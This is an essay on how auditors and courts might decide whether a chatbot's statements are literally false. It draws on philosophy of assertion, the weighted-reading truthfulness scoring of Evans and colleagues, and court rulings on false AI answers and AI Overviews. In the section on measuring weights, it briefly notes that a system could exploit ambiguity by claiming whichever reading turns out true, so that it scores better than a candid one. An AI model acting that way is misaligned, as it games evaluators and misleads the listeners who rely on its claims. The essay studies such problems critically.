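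Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions of language also determine most of what looks like guesswork about context. Readers tend to find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd because it seems to call Reagan "her", even though the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer a grammatical rule that when the second half of a sentence runs parallel to the first, an unstressed object pronoun refers to the object of the first half. Such rules can apply to a chatbot's text without the chatbot intending to follow them, just as people can read a computer's output as chess moves.

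This account suits a literal-truth audit better than the others, because the auditor would apply public rules to a public text without asking about the system's inner states. But the rules do not always pick out one reading. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Phil in response, or that she poked Stanley as well. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence has two underlying structures, each of which fixes who "him" is, but an auditor would still have to decide which structure the passage has. They also say that further work is needed to show how their approach applies to chatbots in cases such as words with vague standards or disputed meanings. In the conference centre example, their approach would probably make "Everyone has left" true, because the chatbot's earlier message made the delegates prominent, though a caretaker about to switch on the alarm might reasonably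 object.

#### The chatbot as a speaker in its own right

Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", as quoted by Stone and Stojnić, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" which makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of its words can depend on things outside the system, including its training data and design. They think that theories of meaning are modelled too closely on human beings. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT.

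Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a more modest appeal to outside facts, made by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. A student called Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, since Gödel proved incompleteness, and it is about Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model also picks up names from people's writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, and they doubt that a model can intend this.

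A literal-truth standard was meant to let auditors check a chatbot's statements without working out what it intended. But if the Whole Hog Thesis is right that chatbots have intentions, and those intentions determine whether "everyone" meant the delegates or the whole building, auditors would have to work out what the chatbot intended to know what it stated. Asking the chatbot afterwards would provide only weak evidence, because its explanation is another output, which may be fitted to the question rather than report an earlier intention.

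#### The company that deploys it

Perhaps the real speaker is the company behind the chatbot, an idea philosophers call proxy assertion. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) retells Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks the words, but he makes the request. An auditor who took this view could ask the conference centre what its updates were meant to cover, and would accept "Everyone has left" as true if the manager had set up the updates to track delegates.

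Williams and Bayne think treating an AI as a proxy works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, because no person has decided on or endorsed the particular sentence. It fits better when an organisation stands behind everything a system outputs, as when a police department's software issues traffic fines. They also relay a dilemma from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, which seems too limited a role for a system that composes its own answers. Someone who speaks freely on another's behalf makes assertions about what that person thinks, and so needs the abilities of any other speaker. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* contains a related argument that treating chatbots as proxies does not settle who is responsible for what they say.

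A company that learns its chatbot's statement was false on the natural reading has a strong incentive to claim that it intended a narrower one. A rule that let the company decide what the statement meant would therefore need to require written evidence from before the statement, such as the instructions the company gave the chatbot.

#### No assertion at all

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for making assertions. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement. But as Williams and Bayne explain this account, sanctions require that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer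 with a button for reporting errors, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its reputation in a way, but a bad reputation doesn't harm it, so it asserts nothing. They see little reason to think current chatbots are different.

Williams and Bayne find this too stark. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something close to asserting, though not yet as an adult does. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same category. Chatbots defend and retract claims. Experimenters have also made some models treat false statements as true by shifting particular internal activity, which Williams and Bayne count as a sign of something like belief. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and that users treat them as meaningful within a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object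 that this view leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator.

An audit could avoid most of these doubts if its rule applied to sentences rather than speakers. Stone and Stojnić distinguish whether a chatbot's sentence expresses a false proposition from whether the chatbot asserted it. On their account, a regulator could forbid systems to output false sentences in informative settings without deciding whether the machine is a speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still object, as would Mallory, because they deny that the sentences have literal meanings.

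The auditor would then need some other way to separate informative sentences from the rest. The entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the deep nature of assertion from the surface features that let a competent speaker recognise one, such as the indicative mood, the usual grammatical form for statements. These features are usually enough for an auditor. They fail for fiction, because a short story is full of indicative sentences that nobody should fact-check, and the auditor has to look at the user's request to know that it was a story. Evans and colleagues raise a subtler case, "I think the sun is bright today", which could be a claim about the sun or about the system's own opinion. They worry that users will trust it as a claim about the sun while evaluators treat it as one about the system. They suggest reading it as a direct claim about the sun unless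 the system has clearly disavowed that reading.

### Letting listeners decide

Evans and colleagues handle ambiguity by considering how listeners are likely to interpret a statement, rather than what the system or its deployer intended. They want a truthfulness standard to protect listeners from false beliefs, so they count a reading as more plausible the more likely a listener is to adopt it. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", where "biggest" might mean tallest or largest in volume. Everest is the tallest, in the usual sense of having the highest summit, but it does not have the largest volume.

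Under their proposal, evaluators first give each reading a weight for how plausible it is. They then give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results. The scores here are easy, with 1 for height and 0 for volume. The weights below are invented for illustration. If nine listeners in ten would take "biggest" to mean tallest, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the statement scores

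0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If only seven in ten listeners would interpret it that way, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same sentence about the same mountain passes with the first group and fails with the second.

The verdict now depends partly on how listeners understand the words. Surveyors have measured Everest very precisely, but an auditor also needs to know what people take "biggest" to mean. Climbers and geologists might well understand it differently, and a chatbot talks to both, so somebody must decide which listeners to survey. Checking falsity therefore loses some of its original appeal. Evaluators still don't have to trace what any particular user came to believe, but they do have to predict how users in general would understand the words.

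The result also depends on which readings the evaluators think to list. "Tallest" can refer to height above sea level or height from base to summit, and by the second measure Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which rises from the sea floor, is taller than Everest. In the earlier example, the listeners gave the weights 0.9 and 0.1. If one in six of those who thought of height had the base-to-summit measure in mind, the 0.9 splits into 0.75 for a true reading and 0.15 for a false one. The score then drops from 0.9 to 0.75 and the statement fails because an evaluator noticed another distinction, even though the listeners' interpretations and the known facts about Everest are the same.

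Evans and colleagues offer one way to measure the weights. Evaluators would ask listeners how likely the AI would be to claim, if asked to clarify, that it intended a given reading, so they wouldn't need to establish what it really intended. But this could reward a system for having a bad reputation. If knowledgeable listeners expect a system to claim whichever reading turns out to be true, they will give that reading a high probability, and the system's ambiguous statements will score better than those of a more candid system. Evaluators could avoid this by asking listeners what they took the sentence to mean.

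An average can also hide the fact that some listeners received a false claim. A score of 0.7 might mean that evaluators think a clear claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, but in the Everest case it means that three listeners in ten received a claim that is certainly false. Claimify, a claim-extraction method, discards sentences whose meaning readers would probably disagree about, so it would avoid this problem by leaving the sentence unchecked. Weighting keeps the sentence in the audit, which seems better when the ambiguity is convenient for the speaker. For example, a seller whose product is the "biggest" on only one measure should not escape scrutiny because the word is unclear.

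Evans and colleagues accept that deciding what a statement claims takes interpretation, and they propose doing this as a separate step before evaluation. An independent process would list the claims in each statement, reading it in light of the statements before it, and give every evaluator the same list. The evaluators would be more consistent, because one wouldn't check volume while another checked height. Outsiders could see which decisions were about meaning and which were about evidence. Developers might also be able to automate one step before the other.

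Publishing the weights makes the judgment more open. If an auditor publishes the weights 0.7 and 0.3, the company that made the chatbot can commission its own survey and contest them, which it could not do if the auditor had only announced that the statement was false. Evaluators who all receive the same reading will also tend to agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't show that a different interpreter would have given them the same reading. To test whether falsity can be adjudicated, the auditor would have to give the original statement to several interpreters working separately and compare their lists and weights before anyone checked the facts.

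## How do courts decide that a statement is false?

English libel courts decide what a statement means before they consider evidence of whether it is true, which is roughly the order Evans and colleagues recommend for AI. A judge decides, usually at an early hearing, which single meaning an article would convey to an ordinary reasonable reader. The judge reads the article, hears no witnesses about how readers understood it, and ignores what the writer intended. A defendant who says the article was true must then show that this meaning is substantially true. Lord Justice Diplock acknowledged in *Slim v Daily Telegraph* (1968) that the same words can mean different things to different readers, and that the law nevertheless picks one meaning as the right one. Evans and colleagues would instead give weight to several readings.

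The meaning a court picks can decide the case. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the *Guardian* that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments", and the association sued. The High Court judge held that Singh had made a factual claim that the association promoted treatments it knew did not work. To defend the statement with that meaning, Singh would have had to prove what the association's officers believed. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that he had only given an opinion on whether the evidence supported the treatments. The association then dropped its claim, without either court having weighed the medical evidence.

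When one company sues another over an advertisement under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and advertising, American courts presume that a literally false claim deceived consumers. If the claim is true or ambiguous, the company that sues normally needs evidence, such as a survey, that it misled them. In *Time Warner Cable v. DIRECTV* (2007), a federal appeals court in New York held that an advertisement open to more than one reasonable reading cannot be literally false. Under that rule, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" would not be literally false, because "biggest" can refer to height or volume, and a company that sued over it would normally need evidence that it misled consumers.

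The same court also found a literal falsehood that the advertisement implied but never stated. William Shatner, playing Captain Kirk, told the owners of big-screen televisions that "settling for cable would be illogical". The judges held that in context viewers could only take this to mean that cable's high-definition picture was worse than satellite's, which was untrue. American courts call this falsity by necessary implication. The judges therefore had to decide which implications a viewer could not avoid, even under a rule limited to literal falsity.

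### True answers that mislead

The defence of literal truth is best known from perjury law. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, gave evidence under oath after his company went bankrupt. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. He had personally had an account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction because his answer was literally true, even though a listener would probably infer from it that he had never had an account of his own.

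The justices thought that when Bronston did not answer the question, the lawyer should have noticed and asked it again. Evans and colleagues offer chatbot users a similar remedy, truthfulness amplification. Further questioning suits a hearing, where a trained questioner is already suspicious of the witness, better than it suits a person asking a chatbot about a lift.

A footnote in *Bronston* sets a limit on the defence. The trial judge had told the jury about somebody who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answers "five". The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because it understates a number in reply to a question about that number. The justices were using the question to determine what the answer stated. Some theorists of meaning would say that the words state only that the person went in five times, which is true of anyone who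 went in 50 times.

### The man who borrowed $110,000

The U.S. Supreme Court faced almost exactly the problem described in that footnote half a century later, in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a former member of Chicago's city council, took out three loans from one bank: $110,000 in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, became responsible for collecting its loans. In February 2018 a company working for the FDIC sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, the $219,000 he had borrowed plus interest.

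Thompson phoned the company, which recorded the call. He said he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from". He accepted that he owed money, but said "I borrowed . . . I think it was $110,000". Six days later he spoke to two FDIC contractors. According to their notes, he mentioned a loan of $110,000 for home improvement. He had actually put the $110,000 into a law firm.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. Prosecutors charged Thompson with two counts, one for each call. In the first, they alleged that he had falsely stated both that he "only owed" $110,000 and that any higher amount was incorrect. The word "only" does not appear in the sentence that the Supreme Court quotes from the recording. The prosecutors had in effect done their own claim extraction, and the claim they extracted included the disputed reading.

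The jury convicted him on both counts. Thompson argued that he had told the literal truth, since he did borrow $110,000 and merely left out the other two loans. The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Chicago, declined to decide whether his statements were literally true because, in their view, the statute also covered misleading statements, and his were at least misleading. Howe notes in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges* that Thompson served four months in prison.

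#### What the justices decided

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the lower courts had misread the statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "false" means "not true", and that some misleading statements are true. He took two examples from the oral argument. A tennis player may say that she "won the championship" when her opponent forfeited. A doctor may tell a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations when 99 of the patients died. Both statements could be true but misleading. The word "any" in "any false statement" did not extend the statute to true statements, just as a rule about any Ford owner covers only people who own Fords.

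Roberts also pointed out that many American statutes prohibit "false or misleading" statements, so Congress evidently knew how to include misleading ones when it wanted to. In *Williams v. United States* (1982), which concerned a man who had deposited bad cheques, the Court held that a cheque is not an assertion and so cannot be true or false. Roberts concluded from this that a conviction requires a statement that a court can characterise as false, and that an omission that makes a true statement misleading is not enough.

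All nine justices adopted this literal-truth standard for a criminal statute. But it did not settle Thompson's case, because the government also argued that his words were false. The justices left that question to the Seventh Circuit, agreeing with both sides that "at least some context" matters. Thompson had conceded that if he had been asked "did you borrow $269,000?", the reply that he had borrowed $110,000 would have been false.

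Thompson's concession greatly weakens a defence based on literal truth. The question he was asked changes neither the loan records nor the words "I borrowed $110,000", so if the question can make his answer false, the answer must state something like "I borrowed $110,000 in all". On the recorded call Thompson was disputing the balance, and he agreed with the company's agent that he was claiming a "discrepancy". He may have been making a claim about his total borrowing. But he also said "I think", and he may have been remembering his first loan and puzzled by a figure that includes some $50,000 of interest.

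#### Cookies and leaves

Justice Alito joined the opinion and wrote separately, mostly to stress the importance of context. In one of his examples, a mother finds only crumbs on a plate that held twelve cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The girl ate all twelve but says "I ate three." Alito thinks her words are literally true in isolation but false in context, because she is implying that she ate only three. In another example, a father tells his wife that their son was "a big help" with raking the leaves, when the boy did almost nothing. The mother knows that her husband is being ironic, so Alito considers the statement true.

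Like Recanati and Carston, Alito counts much of what others would call suggestion as part of what a speaker states. He wrote that there is "no clear line" between statements that are false in context and those that are merely misleading, so he thought judges should not mention misleading statements to juries. Instead, he thought judges should tell jurors that the statement must be false and let them decide whether it is.

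The cookie example is hard to reconcile with *Bronston*. The girl answers a question about all the cookies with a true remark about some of them, and Bronston answered a question about his own accounts with a true remark about his company's. Alito would call the girl's answer false. The cases differ in that a bankruptcy lawyer can press a witness, and Bronston's answer visibly changed the subject. But an auditor using both rulings to judge literal truth would need to decide which case a chatbot's evasive answer resembled.

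Justice Jackson thought there was little left to decide. The trial judge had told the jury to convict only if Thompson "made the charged false statement[s]", and the jury had convicted. Whether the statements were false was a question for the jury, she wrote, and the jury had answered it. Her argument is strongest on the second call, because the jury specifically found that Thompson had made all of the statements alleged there, including the one about home improvement, which he never claimed was true.

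The formal judgment in *Patrick D. Thompson v. United States* (2025) returned the case to the Seventh Circuit on 22 April 2025. Justice Alito described the appeals court's task as deciding whether any rational jury, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, could find the statements false in context. This is a looser test than whether the statements were false, and passing it does not settle that question, because two rational juries could hear the same recording and reach opposite verdicts, and both verdicts could stand.

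### When everybody agrees that the AI was wrong

In some court cases about AI statements, the parties have not disputed whether the statement was false. The clearest example is a case in Hamm, Germany, in which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were *Fachärzte* (medical specialists) for plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it replied that they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "aesthetic medicine". In reply to a third question, it said they were specialists in "aesthetic treatments".

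A *Facharzt* is a German doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination. Neither man had done so, and two of the three titles do not exist. The association complained on 10 April, and by 23 April the company had admitted that the answers were wrong, calling them a regrettable technical mishap. In court it argued instead that it was not responsible for what an autonomous system produced, and that the chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages, which had never described the two men as specialists.

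The judges did have to interpret the answers, though this took only a few lines. Under German unfair-competition law, a statement is misleading if its audience's understanding of it does not match the facts. The judges considered how an average, reasonably attentive consumer thinking about a cosmetic procedure would understand the answers. They relied on their own knowledge because they belong to the public that such advertising addresses. They concluded that this consumer would take all three titles to mean that the doctors had completed training in plastic and aesthetic surgery. This reading matters for the two invented titles because no medical register could show who holds a title that does not exist.

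The statute sets a broader standard than literal truth, but this did not affect the outcome because the answers were false on any natural reading. The court ordered the company to stop. The ruling is not final. According to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm CMS, the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because responsibility for a chatbot's false answers raises new legal questions.

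In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a statement that was just as plainly wrong, and lost. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT answered that Walters was the treasurer of a gun-rights group and that the complaint accused him of embezzling its money. He had never been its treasurer, and the complaint contained no such accusation. An auditor with the complaint could find the summary false within minutes.

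On 19 May 2025 the court nevertheless gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. One reason was that Riehl had not believed the summary and an ordinary reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The judge also found that Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered harm. yam News found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026. The ruling doesn't mean that the summary was true, because under American defamation law a false statement is not defamatory if no reasonable reader would take it as fact, however easy it is to disprove.

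German judges have been less willing to assume that readers are so sceptical. The company in Hamm argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The judges replied that this is not generally true, and that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it believed its customers distrusted them. The courts were considering different readers, since Riehl was a journalist checking one document and the clinic's visitors were choosing a doctor. If whether a sentence counts as an assertion depends on its audience, the same output could be an assertion on a clinic's website but not in a journalist's test.

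### How much of the answer counts

Frankfurt's regional court had to decide whether one sentence could make a longer answer false. The answer was an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its search results, and it explained how surgeons lengthen a penis. It included the claim that the part hidden inside the body "is severed and moved to the outside". In July 2025, a group of doctors who perform such operations asked the court for an emergency order. They said readers would think surgeons cut through the penis itself, rather than only the ligaments that hold it in place.

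The parties argued about what the overview told its readers, and nobody seems to have disagreed about the surgery itself. The court refused the order on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the judges accepted that the sentence could alarm somebody who read only that sentence. But they found that a reader of the whole overview would understand the operation, because the bullet points below explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments. They called the statement "ultimately not false".

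heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* gives a different account, in which the statement was false but the context could "heal" the error. On this account the mistake was not serious enough, for an average user who read the whole text, to justify an injunction under competition law. For the doctors the difference hardly mattered, since they lost either way. Under a literal-truth standard it would decide the case, because a system that outputs a false sentence and then corrects it has still output a false sentence. An auditor who split the overview into separate claims would probably have marked this one refuted, unless the method kept the bullet points as background.

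The Frankfurt decision concerned only emergency relief, so the doctors could still bring a full lawsuit. Neither account reports an appeal. The judges did accept that an objectively false AI Overview might unlawfully obstruct a business, particularly on medical subjects, where they expected the overviews to be especially accurate and clear.

Older newspaper cases show that courts in different countries differ on how much of a text to consider together. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords considered a story with doctored photographs that seemed to show two soap-opera actors in pornographic poses. The text below explained that the pictures were fakes. The judges held that the story had to be read as a whole, and that the actors could not base their claim on readers who looked only at the pictures and headline. German courts, by contrast, have long protected people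 against front-page claims that readers can understand without reading the article inside, as a Munich court noted in 2026 when judging two AI Overviews.

### Who has to prove it

That case produced the most detailed ruling so far on whether an AI's statements were false. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews that appeared in January when somebody searched for the name of their online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. The other mentioned signs of fraud. Both cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

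The Munich court first determined what the overviews said. It asked what an unprejudiced and reasonable public would understand from them, starting from the wording and considering the visible context, not what Google intended or how the publishers felt about the words. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that an overview is a complete statement that readers can understand on its own, with no sign that it might be unreliable. The Frankfurt court had accepted that bullet points inside an overview could correct a faulty sentence, but the Munich court did not accept that web pages outside the overview could.

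Next the judges classified each claim as fact or opinion. They treated a claim as factual if evidence could in principle show whether it was correct. Under German constitutional law, an opinion cannot be true or false, but a court can still prohibit one that does serious damage and rests on false facts. The table shows how they dealt with the claims.

| Claim about the publishers | Fact or opinion | What decided it | Prohibited? |
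|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | It rested mainly on a link to other firms, which the court treated as untrue | Yes |
| They are connected with certain other firms | Fact | A sworn statement denied it, and Google offered nothing specific in reply | Yes |
| They lure customers into "subscription traps" | Opinion | Customer reviews complained of poor service, not of unwitting subscriptions | Yes |
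| They bill people on the strength of phone calls that never took place | Fact | The cited article was about another company | Yes, for the parent company |
| They demand payment twice, keep changing names, don't unlock paid content and can't be reached | Fact | Google had to show that this was true, and anonymous reviews did not | Yes |
| They work with a certain debt-collection firm | Fact | The publishers had to show that this was false, and their sworn statement did not cover it | No |
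| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Neither | The words were in neither overview | No |

The line between fact and opinion is not obvious here. The publishers had described all of these as untrue statements of fact. In the publishers' wording, the "subscription traps" claim was that the companies got customers to sign up unknowingly for paid subscriptions, which one could investigate by asking customers. The judges thought the claim was mainly evaluative and called it an opinion, but they called "ignores written enquiries" a fact. Another careful court might have classified both the same way.

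On the remaining factual claims, the outcome often depended on which side had the burden of proof. German law put the burden on Google for four of the claims because they were damaging. Google produced complaints from review sites and forums, some of which mentioned changes of name, but the publishers denied them, and the judges thought reviews by unknown users could not prove anything. The court therefore treated the four claims as untrue "in procedural terms". The claim about working with a debt collector wasn't damaging in the same way, so the publishers had to prove it false. They had offered no evidence on it, so the court let it stand.

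An auditor using JSFactCheckBench's labels would probably have marked all five of these factual claims "not enough information". A judge has to rule for one side or the other, so a court may find a statement untrue only because a party failed to prove it true. That is more likely here because the publishers asked for an interim order, for which sworn statements can replace full proof. Evans and colleagues don't set the threshold for suspected falsehoods, and a regulator who adopted that threshold would also have to decide how to treat damaging claims that nobody can verify.

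The case in the last row of the table comes closest to the line between stating and suggesting. A reader might well have concluded from the overviews that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but neither text said so. The court said it could prohibit an implied message only if it was a factual claim that readers could not avoid inferring. A looser rule would require speakers to foresee and reject every conclusion that people might draw. Like the American rule on necessary implication, this test requires a judge to decide how inevitable an inference is.

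The Munich ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 12 June 2026). Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court hearing a trademark case decided that a reasonable user sees AI Overviews as a search format that relays other people's web pages. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, finds the two rulings compatible because the AI texts in the Berlin case largely kept to their sources, while those in the Munich case invented connections. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) lists courts in Hamburg, Frankfurt, Hamm and Munich among the German courts moving towards holding companies liable for what their AI systems state. The German courts have agreed more about who is liable than about what is false.

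### Facts or meaning

In Hamm, the company admitted the falsehood and disputed only whether it was responsible. In Munich, the judges separated facts from opinions, and then the main question was whether the factual claims had any basis. Frankfurt was about meaning, because both sides agreed on the facts of the surgery and the judges had only to decide how much of the overview a reader would take in. *Walters* was decided partly on fault and harm, and partly on whether a reader would take the words as a factual claim. In *Thompson*, the loans were documented, so the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether "I borrowed $110,000" meant "in all". *Bronston* and the Singh case were also about meaning.

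These cases probably make falsity look harder to settle than it usually is. People rarely sue over easily checked facts, such as the capital of Australia, and a company that has published a clear falsehood has good reason to correct it quietly. In two other American suits, brought against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck and the solar company Wolf River Electric, the courts have not yet considered whether the statements were true, according to yam News. A regulator who audited ordinary chatbot answers would find many like the one about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, where the company conceded the error within two weeks and the judges needed only an ordinary understanding of a job title to recognize it.

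## Can a vague or rounded statement be false?

A German doctor either has passed the examination for a *Facharzt* title or has not, so the judges in Hamm could check the chatbot's answers against a definite fact. Few words have a test like this to settle whether they apply. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, call an expression vague if somebody who knows all the relevant facts can still be unsure whether it applies. Their example is a row of colour patches that shades gradually from red to pink. A person who sees every patch clearly will still hesitate over some in the middle, and those patches are borderline cases of "red". An auditor can't settle a borderline case by gathering more evidence, because someone who had all the evidence could still be unsure.

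Vague words also give rise to the old sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One stone is not a heap. Two stones are not a heap either, since a single stone can hardly make the difference. If two are not, then three are not. After 99 such steps, we conclude that 100 piled stones are not a heap. Every step looks true, but the conclusion looks false. Anyone who rejects a step has to accept that somewhere in the series one extra stone turns a non-heap into a heap. Beall, in *Vague Intensions*, traces the difficulty to a conflict between two strong appearances. Vague words seem to have no cutoffs, yet they mark real distinctions in the world, which seems to require cutoffs.

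### What is an auditor to make of a borderline claim?

Suppose a lecture hall's chatbot tells a visitor that a talk "will start around 2pm", and the auditor has a recording that shows exactly when it started. Most people would accept the statement if the talk started at 2:05 and reject it if it started at 2:50. A start at 2:20 is a borderline case.

The best-known defence of epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries, is Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994). On this view, there is a last moment at which a talk can start and still start "around 2pm". The boundary depends on how all speakers of the language use the words, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace, and it would move if they used them slightly differently. So the statement about the 2:20 talk is either true or false, but nobody can know which. One step in the sorites argument is also false, and nobody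 can know which one. Braun and Sider reject epistemicism because they think a vague word has many equally good candidate meanings, and nothing about how people use the word selects one of them.

Supervaluationists also think that a vague word has many candidate meanings. They call a sentence true if it is true on every admissible way of sharpening its words, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible ways of sharpening "around 2pm" run from "within 10 minutes of 2pm" to "within 30 minutes". Then the chatbot's statement is true of the 2:05 start, false of the 2:50 one and neither for 2:20. The view has odd results. If a patch lies on the border between pink and red, "the patch is pink or the patch is red" is true, because every sharpening puts the patch on one side or the other. But neither half of the sentence is true, so somebody who said it would have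 no answer if asked which. Braun and Sider object that this doesn't fit the ordinary idea of truth.

Other philosophers think truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. "Around 2pm" might be completely true for any start up to 10 minutes late, then become steadily less true, reaching 0 at 30 minutes. If the event starts at 2:20, the statement's degree of truth is (30 − 20) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5. Each step of the sorites is then very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up over 99 steps. The difficulty is that nothing in the way people talk about times makes the statement 0.5 true rather than 0.45. Degrees would fit easily into the procedure of Evans and colleagues, who already give each reading of a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, but evaluators would have to choose the curve that sets the degrees.

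Braun and Sider argue, more radically, that almost no sentence of English is true or false, because nearly every word is at least a little vague. "Barry Bonds swung a bat" is neither true nor false until somebody settles which kind of bat it is about, and they think the same holds for a vague sentence, which has many slightly different candidate meanings. Even "Snow is white" and "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" are neither true nor false on this view. Braun and Sider call a sentence "approximately true" if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise, and "approximately false" if it is false on every one. They don't think people should talk differently, because ignoring vagueness, as speakers normally do, does no harm when a sentence is approximately true or approximately false. They say ordinary speakers come as close as anyone can to telling the truth by saying what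 is approximately true.

One objection to *Vague, So Untrue* is that it is written in English, which is vague, so by its own standard its claims are not true. Braun and Sider accept this, but reply that their claims are approximately true, which is all they ask of anyone else. They also think their view matches how people respond to the sorites paradox. When pressed to name the stone that makes a heap, people who haven't studied philosophy tend to say that it depends what you mean by "heap".

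If Braun and Sider are right, a literal-truth standard that penalised only strictly false sentences would penalise almost nothing. It would not even penalise "The capital of Australia is Sydney", because "capital" is not perfectly precise. The standard would have to forbid approximate falsehoods instead. An auditor would still treat the Sydney sentence the same way, and the change doesn't settle how to treat a rounded time such as 2:20.

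| Talk starts at | Williamson | Supervaluationism | Degrees of truth | Braun and Sider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | True | True | 1 | Approximately true |
| 2:20 | True or false, but nobody can know which | Neither | 0.5 | Neither approximately true nor approximately false |
| 2:50 | False | False | 0 | Approximately false |

### Why an audit needs a tolerance

The four views agree in practice about 2:05 and 2:50, so an auditor who checks only clear cases doesn't need to choose between them. For 2:20, the verdict depends on the view. Under supervaluationism the statement is not false, so it complies with a rule against falsehoods. On Williamson's view it may well be false. Evans and colleagues would penalise statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, so under their standard an auditor who followed Williamson and put the chance of falsehood at one half might have to penalise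 it. If truth comes in degrees, someone has to decide how true a statement must be to pass.

A regulator could get auditors to agree on vague statements by setting a tolerance, meaning how far the facts may differ from the words before an auditor marks a statement false. For example, a rule might allow 15 minutes either way when a statement says "around" a time. Any auditor who knew the actual time would then reach the same verdict. "Around 2:00" would be false for a start at 2:16 but not for one at 2:15, but speed limits also have this fault and work well enough.

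Neither the recording of the talk nor a dictionary shows what the tolerance should be. Twenty minutes matters much more to a visitor with a train to catch than to somebody with the afternoon free. Without a published tolerance, auditors may also disagree about which cases are borderline. The range of 10 to 30 minutes used above is only one reasonable choice. An auditor who thought "around 2pm" allowed at most 15 minutes either way would call the statement plainly false for a talk that started at 2:20. Braun and Sider, who write about "legitimate" ways of making a sentence precise, concede that "legitimate" is itself vague.

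### Rounded figures

Numbers look more precise than words like "around". Suppose a chatbot says that the Veldmere museum holds 5,000 model ships, and the true count is 4,970, 4,600 or 3,500. If "5,000" means exactly 5,000, the statement is false in each case. Braun and Sider treat numbers this way in their example of a jar that contains 256,292 pennies. "The number of pennies in the jar is 256,291" is very close, but it is not approximately true in their sense, because it is false on every way of making it more precise.

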